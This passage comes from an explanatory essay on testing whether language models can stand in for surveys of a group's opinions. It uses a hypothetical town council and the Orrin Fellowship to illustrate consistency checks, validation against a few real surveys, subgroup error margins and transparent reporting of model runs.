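Fixing one fault could worsen another. Training a version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made it meet all the expectations about differences between men and women, but its score on the basic consistency test fell from 44% to 19%.

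Some of the failures may be trivial. If a model's ratings are 3.0 for men and 3.1 for women, an overall average of 3.2 fails the first test although it is only 0.1 too high. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, so current models might do better. But the tests are cheap enough for any institution to run on the model it plans to use.

The Orrin Fellowship's membership records would allow a more precise test. Suppose 40% of members are under 40, and a model estimates support for opening the shops at 75% among them and 50% among older members. Its estimate for all members should be 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%. If it gives 80%, at least one of the three figures is wrong. Correct reports of majority views on connected proposals can contradict each other, as with the Fellowship's school, but the overall percentage must equal the weighted average of the percentages for each age group. Passing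 this test doesn't prove that a model is accurate, since a model that swapped supporters and opponents in every estimate would also pass.

### Checks before use

The only way to find out whether a model is accurate about a group is to compare its answers with the group's own. But once an institution has surveyed people on a question, it no longer needs the model's answer. The comparison is worth the expense only if the institution then uses the model for other questions, and Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that success on one task carries over to another.

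Suppose the town council wants Orrin members' views on 20 local proposals but can afford to survey them on only five. It should choose the five at random, so that they aren't all easy ones, and keep the results away from whoever runs the model. Before the first run, the council should write down

- the exact questions, and the group they ask about;
- the models, wordings, settings and number of runs;
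- how large an error would make the model unusable.

If the model does no better on the five surveyed proposals than an even split or the figures for the whole town, the council has no reason to use it for the other 15.

A perfect result on five proposals would still leave some doubt, because if the model were badly wrong on 4 of the 20, a random choice of five would have a 28% chance of missing all four. The council should therefore not rely on the model alone for any proposal where a mistake would be serious.

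The council should also check the match for each group the decision affects, since a good overall match can hide large errors about smaller groups. If only 60 of 400 respondents are under 30, the margin of error for them is about 13 points, so the council needs to interview more young members before making claims about them.

When the council publishes the estimates, it should include every run. "Eight set-ups put support at between 41% and 66%" is less impressive than "66% support", but readers can see from the range that the model can't establish which side has the majority. The council should also give the exact model version and the date of each run, because companies can update models without notice.

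If the model fails these checks, the council still has five real surveys. For the other proposals, it could hold a members' meeting or ask a few questions at a time in later surveys. Until then, it should say that it doesn't know what members think.
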